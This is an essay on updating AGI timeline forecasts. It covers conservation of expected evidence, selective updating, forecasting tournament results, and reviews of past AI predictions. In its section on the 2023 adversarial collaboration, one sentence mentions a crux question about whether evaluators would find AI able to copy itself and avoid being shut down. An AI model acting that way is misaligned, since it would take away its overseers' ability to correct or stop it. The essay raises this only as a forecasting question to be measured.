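A forecaster can estimate every likelihood ratio carefully and still get a bad forecast by using only some of them. For example, they might update on the trend when time horizons rise, but point out that the measurements are noisy when growth slows. Each response may be reasonable on its own, so selective updating is hard to notice in oneself, but a basic rule of probability makes it easier to detect.

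### Conservation of expected evidence

If you knew that tomorrow's news would raise your probability, you should raise it today. More generally, the average of your possible future posteriors, weighted by their probability, must equal your present probability. For a claim H and an observation E that may or may not occur,

$$P(H)=P(H\mid E)\,P(E)+P(H\mid \text{not-}E)\,P(\text{not-}E)$$

Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). It follows from splitting the probability of H into the cases where E occurs and the cases where it doesn't.

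Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance by 2039 and is 90% sure that next year's models will pass a certain test. The forecasts after a pass and after a failure, weighted by the chance of each result, must average 20%. If a pass would raise the forecast to 21%, a failure must lower it to 11%, because 0.9 × 21% + 0.1 × 11% = 20%. If a failure would lower it only to 19%, a pass should raise it only to about 20.1%.

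Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. The courts treated a bad life as proof of guilt, but they treated a good life as proof too, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. Anyone who followed a single trial would have heard only one of these arguments, but Spee heard both. Yudkowsky gives this as the reason scientists write down their predictions in advance.

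The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a related complaint, which he called an unfair rant. People expected him to shorten his timeline whenever an impressive AI result came out, without asking what he had predicted. If he had expected that much progress, his forecast already included it. He guessed that people had noticed his timeline was longer than theirs and wanted to know why. In that case, they should have asked why the result didn't imply a short timeline, not why he hadn't changed his mind.

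Shah is right that nobody can tell how much a result should change his forecast without knowing what he expected. But having expected a result doesn't always justify leaving a forecast unchanged. If a pass is at all more likely when AGI is near, a forecaster who was 90% sure of a pass should still slightly raise their probability that AGI is near, and should have been ready to lower it much more after a failure. Anyone who gives this reason for not updating should be able to name a failure that would have lengthened their timeline.

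### When a forecast can move in a predictable direction

You can sometimes predict which way your forecast will move without breaking the rule. The forecaster in the example above is 90% sure that their forecast will rise, but the rule holds because the rise would be small and the unlikely fall would be large. People often think the rule forbids such predictions, and Demski's *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) lists this misreading first among its errors.

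A long series of small changes in one direction is not proof of bias, because a forecast with a deadline usually falls gradually as time passes without the event. If you give AGI a 30% chance of arriving in the next ten years, spread evenly, and get no other evidence, you should be 97% sure that your forecast for the same deadline will fall to about 28% in a year. The other 3% is the chance that AGI arrives and the forecast rises to 100%, which keeps the average of the possible forecasts, weighted by their probability, at 30%.

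The rule does limit how far a forecast can be expected to move. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that you should never give more than a 1/x chance to your probability rising x-fold. If a forecaster at 20% thought they had a 60% chance of reaching 40%, their average future forecast would be at least 24%, which is higher than their current one.

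This limit matters most for people with very low forecasts. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2030 should be at least 98% sure that they will never raise that forecast to 50%, whatever AI companies release in the meantime. Likewise, someone who is 99% sure that AGI will arrive by then should be at least 98% sure that their forecast will never fall to 50%.

Carlsmith found that one of his own forecasts failed a check of this kind. He had put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant advanced systems by then at 65%. These figures imply a risk of about 8% if such systems exist. But he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when he faced a machine better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion. He concluded that 5% was too low.

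The same check works for timelines. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will complete month-long software projects by the end of 2027. They would put the chance of AGI by 2039 at 40% if that happens and 10% if it doesn't. Their forecast today for AGI by 2039 should therefore be 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10%, or 34%. If they say 20%, at least one of their numbers is wrong, and they can find out which without waiting for 2027.

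However, this assumes your future reaction will be a good one. Carlsmith gives the example of someone afraid of flying, who will think a crash much more likely once on the plane but shouldn't raise their estimate now for that reason. He trusts his future self more than his present one about AI, because his future self will have seen more of it, but he calls this a judgement call.

### Counting only half the results

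Selective updating occurs on both sides of the debate about timelines. A sceptic may say that proving new theorems takes creativity and then, once a model proves some, decide that the proofs only recombined known methods. Carlsmith describes this attitude as "it's not real AI if you can actually do it". The sceptic may be right about the proofs, since a task can turn out to need less creativity than we thought. But if the sceptic would have counted failure as evidence that models lack creativity, success has to be at least some evidence that they have it.

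People who expect AGI soon can explain away failures just as easily. In his debate with Tsvi, Demski blamed the hidden errors in language models' proofs mainly on training them to give users what they ask for. The models also explained category theory well but made basic mistakes on questions unlike those in textbooks. He thought these mistakes might come from answering too quickly, and that better training might fix both problems. He said he hadn't tried the category theory questions on reasoning models.

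Demski considered the possibility that models can't apply ideas to new cases. The proofs of 2026 suggest he was right to think the errors were fixable. But excusing a failure, even correctly, should make success count for less. If models are likely to fail in this way even when AGI is near, they are less likely to succeed in that case, so success is weaker evidence that AGI is near.

For example, suppose a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task if AGI is near and a 40% chance if it is far off. Success raises a 20% forecast that AGI is near to 33%, and failure lowers it to 8%. A forecaster who thinks failure would be easily fixed might put the chance of failure if AGI is near at 55% instead of 20%. Failure then lowers the forecast only to 19%, but success raises it only to 22%.

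Selective updaters give full weight only to results that favor their view. One counts successes in full and excuses failures, while the other does the reverse. All three forecasters start with a 20% probability that AGI is near. The table shows their probabilities after ten tasks of this kind, if the results are independent given whether AGI is near.

| Forecaster | 4 successes, 6 failures | 8 successes, 2 failures |
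|---|---|---|
| Counts both in full | 0.5% | 88% |
| Excuses failures | 70% | 98% |
| Explains away successes | Under 0.1% | 7% |

We would expect about four successes if AGI is far off and eight if it is near. The forecaster who excuses failures therefore comes to think AGI is probably near even when the results clearly show otherwise, and the one who explains away successes makes the opposite mistake, though both could defend each step they took.

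Carlsmith recalls a 2018 conversation in which someone worried about AI said offhand that they would accept observations as grounds for concern, but only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort. Observations could make a forecaster who followed this rule more worried, but never less.

Forecasters can also update selectively without intending to, because companies announce successes much more often than failures. Demski explains that when the answer isn't "yes", people often hear nothing rather than "no". Suppose there is a 60% chance that a company will announce a certain success this year if AGI is near, and a 30% chance if it isn't. An announcement raises a 20% forecast to 33%. A year without one should lower it to 12.5%, but nobody publishes an article reporting that nothing happened, so forecasters will probably miss this second update unless they have written down a date to check.

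### Following the last conversation

Demski's median, which tended to follow whoever he had last talked to, shows a kind of selective updating that has nothing to do with favouring one side. If he knew that talking to Tsvi next week would take him to 30%, he should already be at 30%. If he also knew that talking to Kokotajlo the week after would take him to 60%, he should already be at 60%. He can't be at both, so at least one of these changes would not be a proper response to evidence. (The percentages are invented, since Demski described only his median dates.)

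Swings like this can be detected in a forecasting record with a test based on work by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin. The test adds up the squares of all the changes in the forecast. For someone who follows the rule, the expected total by the time the question is settled is p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. The expected total is 0.16 for a forecast that starts at 20%, and is never more than 0.25. Each swing between 30% and 60% adds 0.09, so three of them total 0.27. One forecaster could exceed the expected total by bad luck, but repeated swings between the same two values are a strong sign of overreaction.

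Demski suggested a good remedy in a post he wrote six years before the debate. Because people who argue for a conclusion tend to choose evidence that supports it, he recommends estimating how convincing a case you would expect from the person, and updating on the difference between that and the case they make. He used to think he should ignore such arguments, but realised that this would mean ignoring a mathematical proof if its author had only tried to prove one side. Under his method, someone who already knows that Tsvi argues well should move towards a later date only if the case is better than they expected, and towards an earlier date if it is worse.

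### Experiments on how people update

The best data on updating come from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (*Small steps to accuracy*, 2020) studied 515 people who answered questions about world politics and could change their forecasts at any time. The researchers measured each person's habits on half of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the other half. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is 2(1 − f)², where f is the probability given to the correct answer. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% scores 0.5.

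An untrained forecaster with average habits would score 0.36, about the same as someone who always assigned a 58% probability to the correct answer. The table shows the predicted score when one habit is a standard deviation below or above average and the others stay average.

| Habit | Below average | Above average |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 0.39 (1.1 forecasts) | 0.33 (2.8 forecasts) |
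| Average size of a change | 0.33 (10 points) | 0.39 (31 points) |
| Share of forecasts that repeat the previous one | 0.35 (1%) | 0.37 (37%) |

The most accurate forecasters made small changes often. Superforecasters, the top 2% in each season, made 5.1 forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points on average, compared with 2 forecasts and 20 points in the main sample.

People in the study who made small changes did better largely because their first forecasts were closer to the truth, so they had less to correct. When the researchers recalculated the final forecasts as if every change had been 20–30% larger, the average score improved by 0.3%. People were therefore not overreacting on average, and the study doesn't support the conclusion that forecasters should make all their changes smaller. Frequent updaters started out no better than anyone else, but their forecasts improved more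 over time.

Training seems to help. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of instruction on topics such as base rates and combining conflicting information, which made them 8–10% more accurate. The researchers wrote in *Scientific American* that the trained group also changed their forecasts more often and by smaller amounts.

For AGI, this suggests putting more work into the prior and reviewing the forecast on a regular schedule. But half of the tournament's questions lasted less than three months, so participants soon found out whether they had been right, while someone forecasting AGI may wait decades. An occasional result, such as METR's report on Anthropic, may also justify a large change, so forecasters shouldn't limit every change to ten points.

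The second experiment tested whether people notice when several reports share a source. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates, while the other saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each combining that estimate with one of the others.

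In one task, the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could work out the original estimates from these numbers and also reach 7.75, but anyone who averaged the numbers they saw would get about 9.9, because the 12 was factored into all four.

The second group's answers were biased in this way in nine out of ten tasks, even though everyone had passed a quiz on how the numbers were produced. Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0, for fully correcting the double counting, to 1, for ignoring it. The median was 0.68 in the second group and 0.05 in the first. Tripling the payments made people spend longer on the tasks but left the bias unchanged. The bias nearly disappeared when there were only two computers, or when the same people saw both versions of the problem. Most people could do the arithmetic but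 hadn't realised they needed to.

People may not learn to correct this mistake from results alone. In the example, the true number was 10, so the biased answer was closer. A forecaster who counts METR's report three times because three people cite it could also end up closer to the truth by luck. Writing down where each piece of evidence came from is more useful.

Evidence on whether people respond more to good news than to bad is less clear. In 2011, Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to estimate their own risk of various misfortunes and then told them the average risk. People changed their estimates more when the average was lower than they had guessed. In 2016, a group including Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that this method can produce the same pattern in unbiased people. Even if the effect is real, we couldn't use it to infer which way timelines are biased, since some people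 hope for AGI and others dread it.

### A dated prior, a list of expected results and a log

A forecaster can guard against these mistakes by keeping a written record. It starts with a dated prior, so that nobody can later count earlier evidence as new. It then lists results that might occur by a certain date, with the probability of each if AGI is near and if it isn't. The list below uses invented probabilities and a prior of 20% for AGI by 2039.

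| Result by the end of 2027 | Probability if AGI by 2039 | Probability if not | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR reports a 50% time horizon above 100 hours | 0.9 | 0.7 | 24% | 8% |
| A model matches GPT-4 after training on as much language as a person encounters | 0.3 | 0.1 | 43% | 16% |
| The leading AI company's revenue falls for two quarters in a row | 0.05 | 0.15 | 8% | 22% |

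The likelihood ratio for METR's result is about 1.3 (0.9 to 0.7) if it happens and one third (0.1 to 0.3) if it doesn't. The list should include some results that would lower the forecast if they happened, such as the fall in revenue. The forecaster should also count an unreported result as one that didn't happen. METR might report no figure above 100 hours because it lacks long enough tasks, and the forecaster should allow for this when choosing the probabilities. Each row starts from 20%, so a forecaster who sees two of the results needs to check whether they share a cause before combining their ratios.

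The third part is a log of every change to the forecast, with its date, size and source, and whether it came from new data or a changed assumption. The forecaster needs to give likelihood ratios for new data, which are observations about the world, and reasons for changed assumptions, which are new judgements about the model or about what AGI requires. Demski's drop from 60% to about 30% during the debate would be a changed assumption, as would most of Cotra's move to a median of 2040.

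Finally, someone else should read the record, preferably someone who expects a different timeline. Before a result is known, this reader can ask, as Spee did, what the forecaster would say if it went the other way. Afterwards, the reader decides whether the result met the description on the list. They can also look for entries that share a source, which people often miss in their own reasoning.

The reader shouldn't strike out every judgement that the forecaster can't fully explain because, as Demski points out, people can have good reasons they can't put into words. But the log should mark such a judgement as an assumption, so that others can see how much of the forecast depends on it.

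### An example from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project's update for the first quarter of 2026 shows why the log should separate data from assumptions. The group moved its forecast for the Automated Coder earlier, partly because of new time-horizon data and partly because it lowered its model's threshold for what an AI system has to achieve to count as one.

| Change | Kind | What the log should record |
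|---|---|---|
| New time-horizon data | New data | The source, what the group had expected, and how probable the data were if an Automated Coder was near and if it wasn't |
| Lower threshold | Changed assumption | The old and new values, the reason, and what would have led the group to raise the threshold |

Finding how much each change contributed takes four calculations. In this simplified version with invented numbers, the Automated Coder was originally ten doublings of the time horizon away, at six months each. The new data put it nine doublings away, at four months each. The lower threshold removes three doublings.

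| | Old threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 60 months | 42 months |
| New data | 36 months | 24 months |

The two changes together bring the date forward by 36 months. Separately, the new data would bring it forward by 24 months and the lower threshold by 18, which adds up to 42. The combined effect is smaller because the three doublings that the lower threshold removes would have taken less time with the new data. No single split between the two changes is correct, so it is best to publish all four numbers. A reader who accepts METR's data but not the new threshold can then see that they should bring the date forward by 24 months.

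The entry for the threshold deserves more scrutiny because the threshold is an assumption, which a forecaster can change at any time. If the group had lowered it after seeing the latest models do well at programming, the two entries would partly count the same observation, since those models would also have raised the time horizon. An outside reader should ask whether disappointing models would have led the group to raise the threshold, because if not, the threshold can only move in the direction that shortens the forecast.

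Lowering a threshold within a model is also different from making the milestone's definition easier to meet. If the group had started calling less capable systems Automated Coders, an earlier date wouldn't mean it expected faster progress. The group would have to start a new forecast in the log for the new target and keep the old one for comparison.

### Hypotheses found after the data

Conservation of expected evidence applies only to hypotheses the forecaster already has, so it doesn't cover what to do when they think of a new one after seeing the evidence.

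Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein explained the shift in 1915, and physicists regard this as strong support for general relativity. But Einstein was already certain of the observation, so its probability was 1 whether or not his theory was true. That makes the likelihood ratio 1, so the observation shouldn't have supported the theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour described this in 1980, and it is now known as the problem of old evidence.

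One response is to ask how probable someone who held the hypothesis, but hadn't seen the data, would have thought the observation was. This is hard to answer honestly for AI, because people often design new theories of progress to fit results they have just seen. Suppose a new theory makes last year's results certain, while the old one gave them a 20% chance. The likelihood ratio seems to be 5 in favour of the new theory. But suppose its author would have been equally ready to propose any of eight versions, depending on the results, and only one version fits. Then the new theory really gave the results a probability of 1/8, and the ratio is about 0.6, which slightly favours the old theory.

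A forecaster can also leave some probability for explanations that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose the two theories on their list start at 30% and 70%, and give an unexpected result probabilities of only 2% and 1%. Bayes' rule raises the first theory to 46%, even though both predicted the result badly. If the forecaster had reserved 10% for an unknown explanation and guessed that it would give the result a 30% chance, the probability of an unknown explanation would now be 72%. That guess has little behind it, but looking for a better theory probably makes more sense here than choosing between the two on the list.

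Shah was extremely surprised when OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game *Dota 2*, worked with a standard training algorithm. He had expected it to need advances in how AI systems break long tasks into parts. He immediately started looking for a new model of AI progress that explained the result, and took more than a year to find one he liked.

During a search like this, the forecaster should record in the log that the old model failed, and should widen their timeline. Once they find a new model, they should give it the prior it would have deserved before the surprise, with a penalty for any details chosen to fit the surprise. They should also add at least one new prediction to the list, because the new model's author can't have designed it to fit a result that nobody has seen.

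## Comparing past forecasts with results

We can now check many of the forecasts made about AI since 2022. If people who count broad evidence did much better than people who wait for narrow signs, that would be a good reason to copy them. But forecasters rarely write down how they weighed the evidence, so we can only compare groups that probably weighed it differently, such as superforecasters and AI experts, or people with short and long timelines.

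### Most people expected slower progress

From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the Institute. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 of these had resolved by mid-2025. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

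| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too pessimistic, but the experts gave each result between 2 and 4 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But better language models raised all the scores, so the true ratio is probably much closer to the ratio for a single result.

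The experts may also have done better simply because people are optimistic about their own field. Climate experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The climate experts were also further off on the price of green hydrogen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

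The experts on the Institute's newer panel also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 they forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% by the time the Institute published these forecasts.

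A reader pointed out that this test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to what some AI could already solve. That makes the experts' error look smaller, although a forecast for 2030 should still have held for longer than a few weeks.

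In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how long a time horizon AI would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The longest at that point was 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so AI had nearly reached both forecasts with more than seven months to go.

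The panel also forecast when the same horizon would reach eight hours. That takes about 1.4 doublings from 3.1 hours, which would happen by early 2027 even at the slower of METR's two rates, one doubling every seven months. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Superforecasters were more pessimistic about AI than experts in 2022 but are now more optimistic, at least on this question. The label "superforecaster" therefore doesn't reliably identify a fixed way of weighing evidence.

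Todd finds the same general pattern over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd says he also underestimated progress. The time-horizon prediction in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), one forecaster's review of their own predictions for the year, was made in January 2026 and was out of date by March.

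### People who expected fast progress

Forecasts from people who already thought AGI was close give a different picture. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the most recent public survey of this kind whose questions have resolved. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, found most of the respondents through its newsletter and X posts. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040.

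Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey respondents' forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. About a third of respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
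| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$4.7 billion | \$16 billion | \$30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

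These forecasters were close on three of the five benchmarks and too low on the other two. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its article, so the 86% may be out of date.) They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected far too little revenue and far too much public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

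The revenue error is surprising because the respondents were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of the year-end total of about \$6.4 billion. But many respondents would have guessed too low even from the year-end total. They expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to \$19.2 billion at most, and it grew 4.8-fold.

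Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. This is the closest thing we have to a test of whether people with short or long timelines have better judgement. The later group scored slightly higher on the benchmark questions, averaging 0.059 against −0.014 on a scale from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time, so it is almost no evidence that either group has better judgement. The test also included few people with very long timelines, whom we would most like to compare. About 80% of the later group still expected such machines by 2040, and at most about one respondent in ten could have shared Tsvi's median of around 2075.

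The scenario *AI 2027* was more ambitious than the survey, and its numerical predictions for 2025 were mostly too fast. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked 15 numerical predictions and estimated the actual pace of progress relative to the predicted pace for each. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the events the scenario described were on schedule.

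- The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about \$20 billion, slightly above the prediction of \$18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached \$500 billion by October, but the scenario had it there in June.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph that the group first published, which contained an error.

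The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group first averaged within each category to keep that topic from dominating. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The category-based average is lower, but the group's reason for preferring it is sensible, because computing power is an input to AI, while the other categories are closer to what AI can do.

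In its August update, the group raised the estimate to 70–90%. It had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where the scenario had done badly. Some of the increase may therefore come from which predictions were counted, and an outside grader would have been better placed to choose them. The group acknowledged that the scenario's biggest numerical error was its prediction of public attention to AI, and that China had not merged its AI projects as predicted.

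*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Of the essay's eight major predictions, it rates three as on track, four as undecided, and one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade).

None of these grades compares the fast view with a slow one. That comparison would be possible only if someone with a median of 2075 had published their own forecasts for revenue, time horizons and SWE-bench in April 2025. A pace of 65% might be much closer to the scenario than to those forecasts, or the forecasts might have been just as accurate as the scenario.

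### Which habits did better

Past forecasts provide some direct evidence about method, mainly on whether to follow trends. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. AI benchmarks change quickly, so predicting no change would presumably have done badly on them.

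Results from the 2025 survey also support extending trends. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave, and suggests that many respondents went wrong on Cybench because they relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extending its past scores. Respondents who extended a trend in revenue also made forecasts that were too low, but they would have been further off had they expected no growth.

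Following a trend means counting broad evidence, so this is a reason to count it when forecasting the next year or so. We can't tell from this how far ahead the trend is worth following.

Respondents also reacted to single results. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, so respondents overreacted but still ended up closer to the result.

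It is hard to go further because so few forecasters explain their reasoning. Of the 317 people who forecast revenue, 33 gave reasons, and Epoch AI found 22 of those too vague to tell which revenue figure the person meant. One panelist explains his method in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, but we can't tell from one person's account whether a method works.

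The best source for a proper comparison is probably the 1.7 million words of explanations that Murphy and colleagues have collected from the Institute's panel. Before the questions resolve, someone could label each explanation by the kind of evidence it uses, and later compare the forecasts' scores.

### Why eight weeks of argument changed so little

If people disagree because they expect different things in the next few years, waiting will settle the disagreement. The Institute tested whether this was the case in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. It recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks, the participants read, argued and looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds as much as possible.

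The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median probability of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments weren't the reason for their change. The groups remained far apart even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well.

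One of the best questions for narrowing the participants' disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Institute expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants by 1.2 percentage points, or about 5%. The economic effects of AI over the next few years and progress in many ordinary AI abilities seemed to matter even less.

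A sceptic at 0.12% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach 20%. No question identified in the study was expected to produce more than a small part of that shift, so most of the disagreement must lie in what the participants believed beforehand or in how they would interpret the same events. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. These two reference classes give very different priors.

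The worried group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. One commenter thought this difference might come from the positions themselves, since people who expect the future to resemble the past can point to the past, while those who expect a break with it have to explain why. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments more reliable, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is itself evidence against the argument.

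A question can have a small expected effect on a sceptic's forecast and still have one answer that would change it a lot. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% sees a 4% chance of a result that would raise their estimate about 17-fold, to 2%. If it doesn't happen, they should fall to about 0.04%, so their average estimate, weighted by probability, stays at 0.12%. The Institute suggests looking for unlikely events of this kind. It also notes that no single question could be expected to settle a disagreement this large, because people who knew of one would already disagree less.

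The study was about catastrophe, so it doesn't directly explain why timelines differ, but it does show that people who agree on one milestone can disagree about the next. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

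### Metaculus dates moved later while scores rose

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has asked since January 2020 when the first "weakly general" AI will be announced. The median forecast in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027 at the end of August 2025 and 17 October 2027 at the end of October. In late July 2026, the site's list of questions showed 23 August 2028. Over those 11 months, the forecast date moved 16 months later, while METR's estimates of the best 50% time horizon rose from about 3 hours to at least 12.

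It looks as though users treated better AI as a reason to expect general AI later. But a median should move later as time passes and nothing happens, and we can work out roughly how far. The August 2025 forecast put 25% of the probability before 9 January 2026, 50% before 19 April 2027 and 75% before 5 June 2030. If we spread it evenly between those dates, about 36% lay before 26 July 2026. Once that date passes without a qualifying system, the forecaster should remove this 36% and find the middle of the other 64%:

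$$36\%+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 64\%=68\%$$

The original forecast reached 68% in about July 2029, so the passage of time alone should have moved the median 27 months later. It moved by only 16. On this calculation, users took what they saw during the year as evidence for an earlier date, which offset almost 11 months of the expected shift.

The 11 months is only a rough estimate, and I would not put much weight on it. Some users may never have returned to update their forecasts, which would keep the published date too early. A quarter of the probability in August 2025 lay on dates that were past or less than five months away, which suggests that some forecasts were already old. Even so, the later date does not prove that users had become more sceptical about AI.

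The question's strict rules are another explanation. Metaculus requires a single unified system to meet every criterion, and one criterion involves the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A trader in the betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave these two requirements as the reason for betting against it. When that market opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025, which passed without the question resolving.

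The rules were just as strict in August 2025, so they can't explain the change by themselves, but they could explain why rising scores had so little effect. Once AI is good enough to meet the other criteria, further progress in mathematics or programming doesn't bring the date closer. Somebody still has to test one system on everything, including the game, and AI companies have little commercial reason to do so. If this is right, the Metaculus date is partly a forecast of whether anyone will run an unusual test, and a forecaster interested in AGI should give it less weight.

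Users may also have decided that current methods lack something important. We can't tell this explanation from the others using the numbers alone, and the site shows little of what users were thinking. The "key factors" on the October 2025 page included a war over Taiwan, with 27 votes, and a joke about an AI going to art school in Vienna, with 22.

### From benchmark accuracy to arrival dates

Benchmark forecasts can be checked against results, but forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be checked yet. A good record on benchmarks is a reason to trust someone's AGI timeline only to the extent that benchmarks bear on when AGI arrives, which people disagree about. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, so both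 could predict every score perfectly without having to change their timelines.

The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a combined forecast depends heavily on how much weight each group gets. Someone who trusted the two groups equally at first could adjust the weights using their record on the four AI results.

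| How the four results count | Weight on the experts | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| They have no bearing on AGI | 50% | 5% |
| As one result, using the average probabilities | 72% | 6.7% |
| As four independent results | 98% | 8.9% |

If benchmark accuracy carries over fully, the second row seems the most reasonable, and it raises the forecast by less than two percentage points. Reweighting can never raise the forecast above 9%, even though both groups' predictions were too low on all four results. To justify a higher forecast, you would have to assume that the groups made the same kind of mistake about AGI as about the benchmarks. That may well be true, but it needs an argument about what the benchmarks measure.

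The answer in 2030 may not help much either. If Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, this will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought this outcome likely. Evidence for long timelines can only build slowly, as years pass without AGI, though an early arrival would quickly discredit them.

Good short-term forecasters don't even agree about the long term. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks. And in the 2025 survey, Cotra came third out of 421, although the date from her 2020 model now looks about twenty years too late. (She had already shortened her timeline by the time of the survey, so this isn't a fair test of her judgement, but it does show that the two kinds of forecast are different tasks.)

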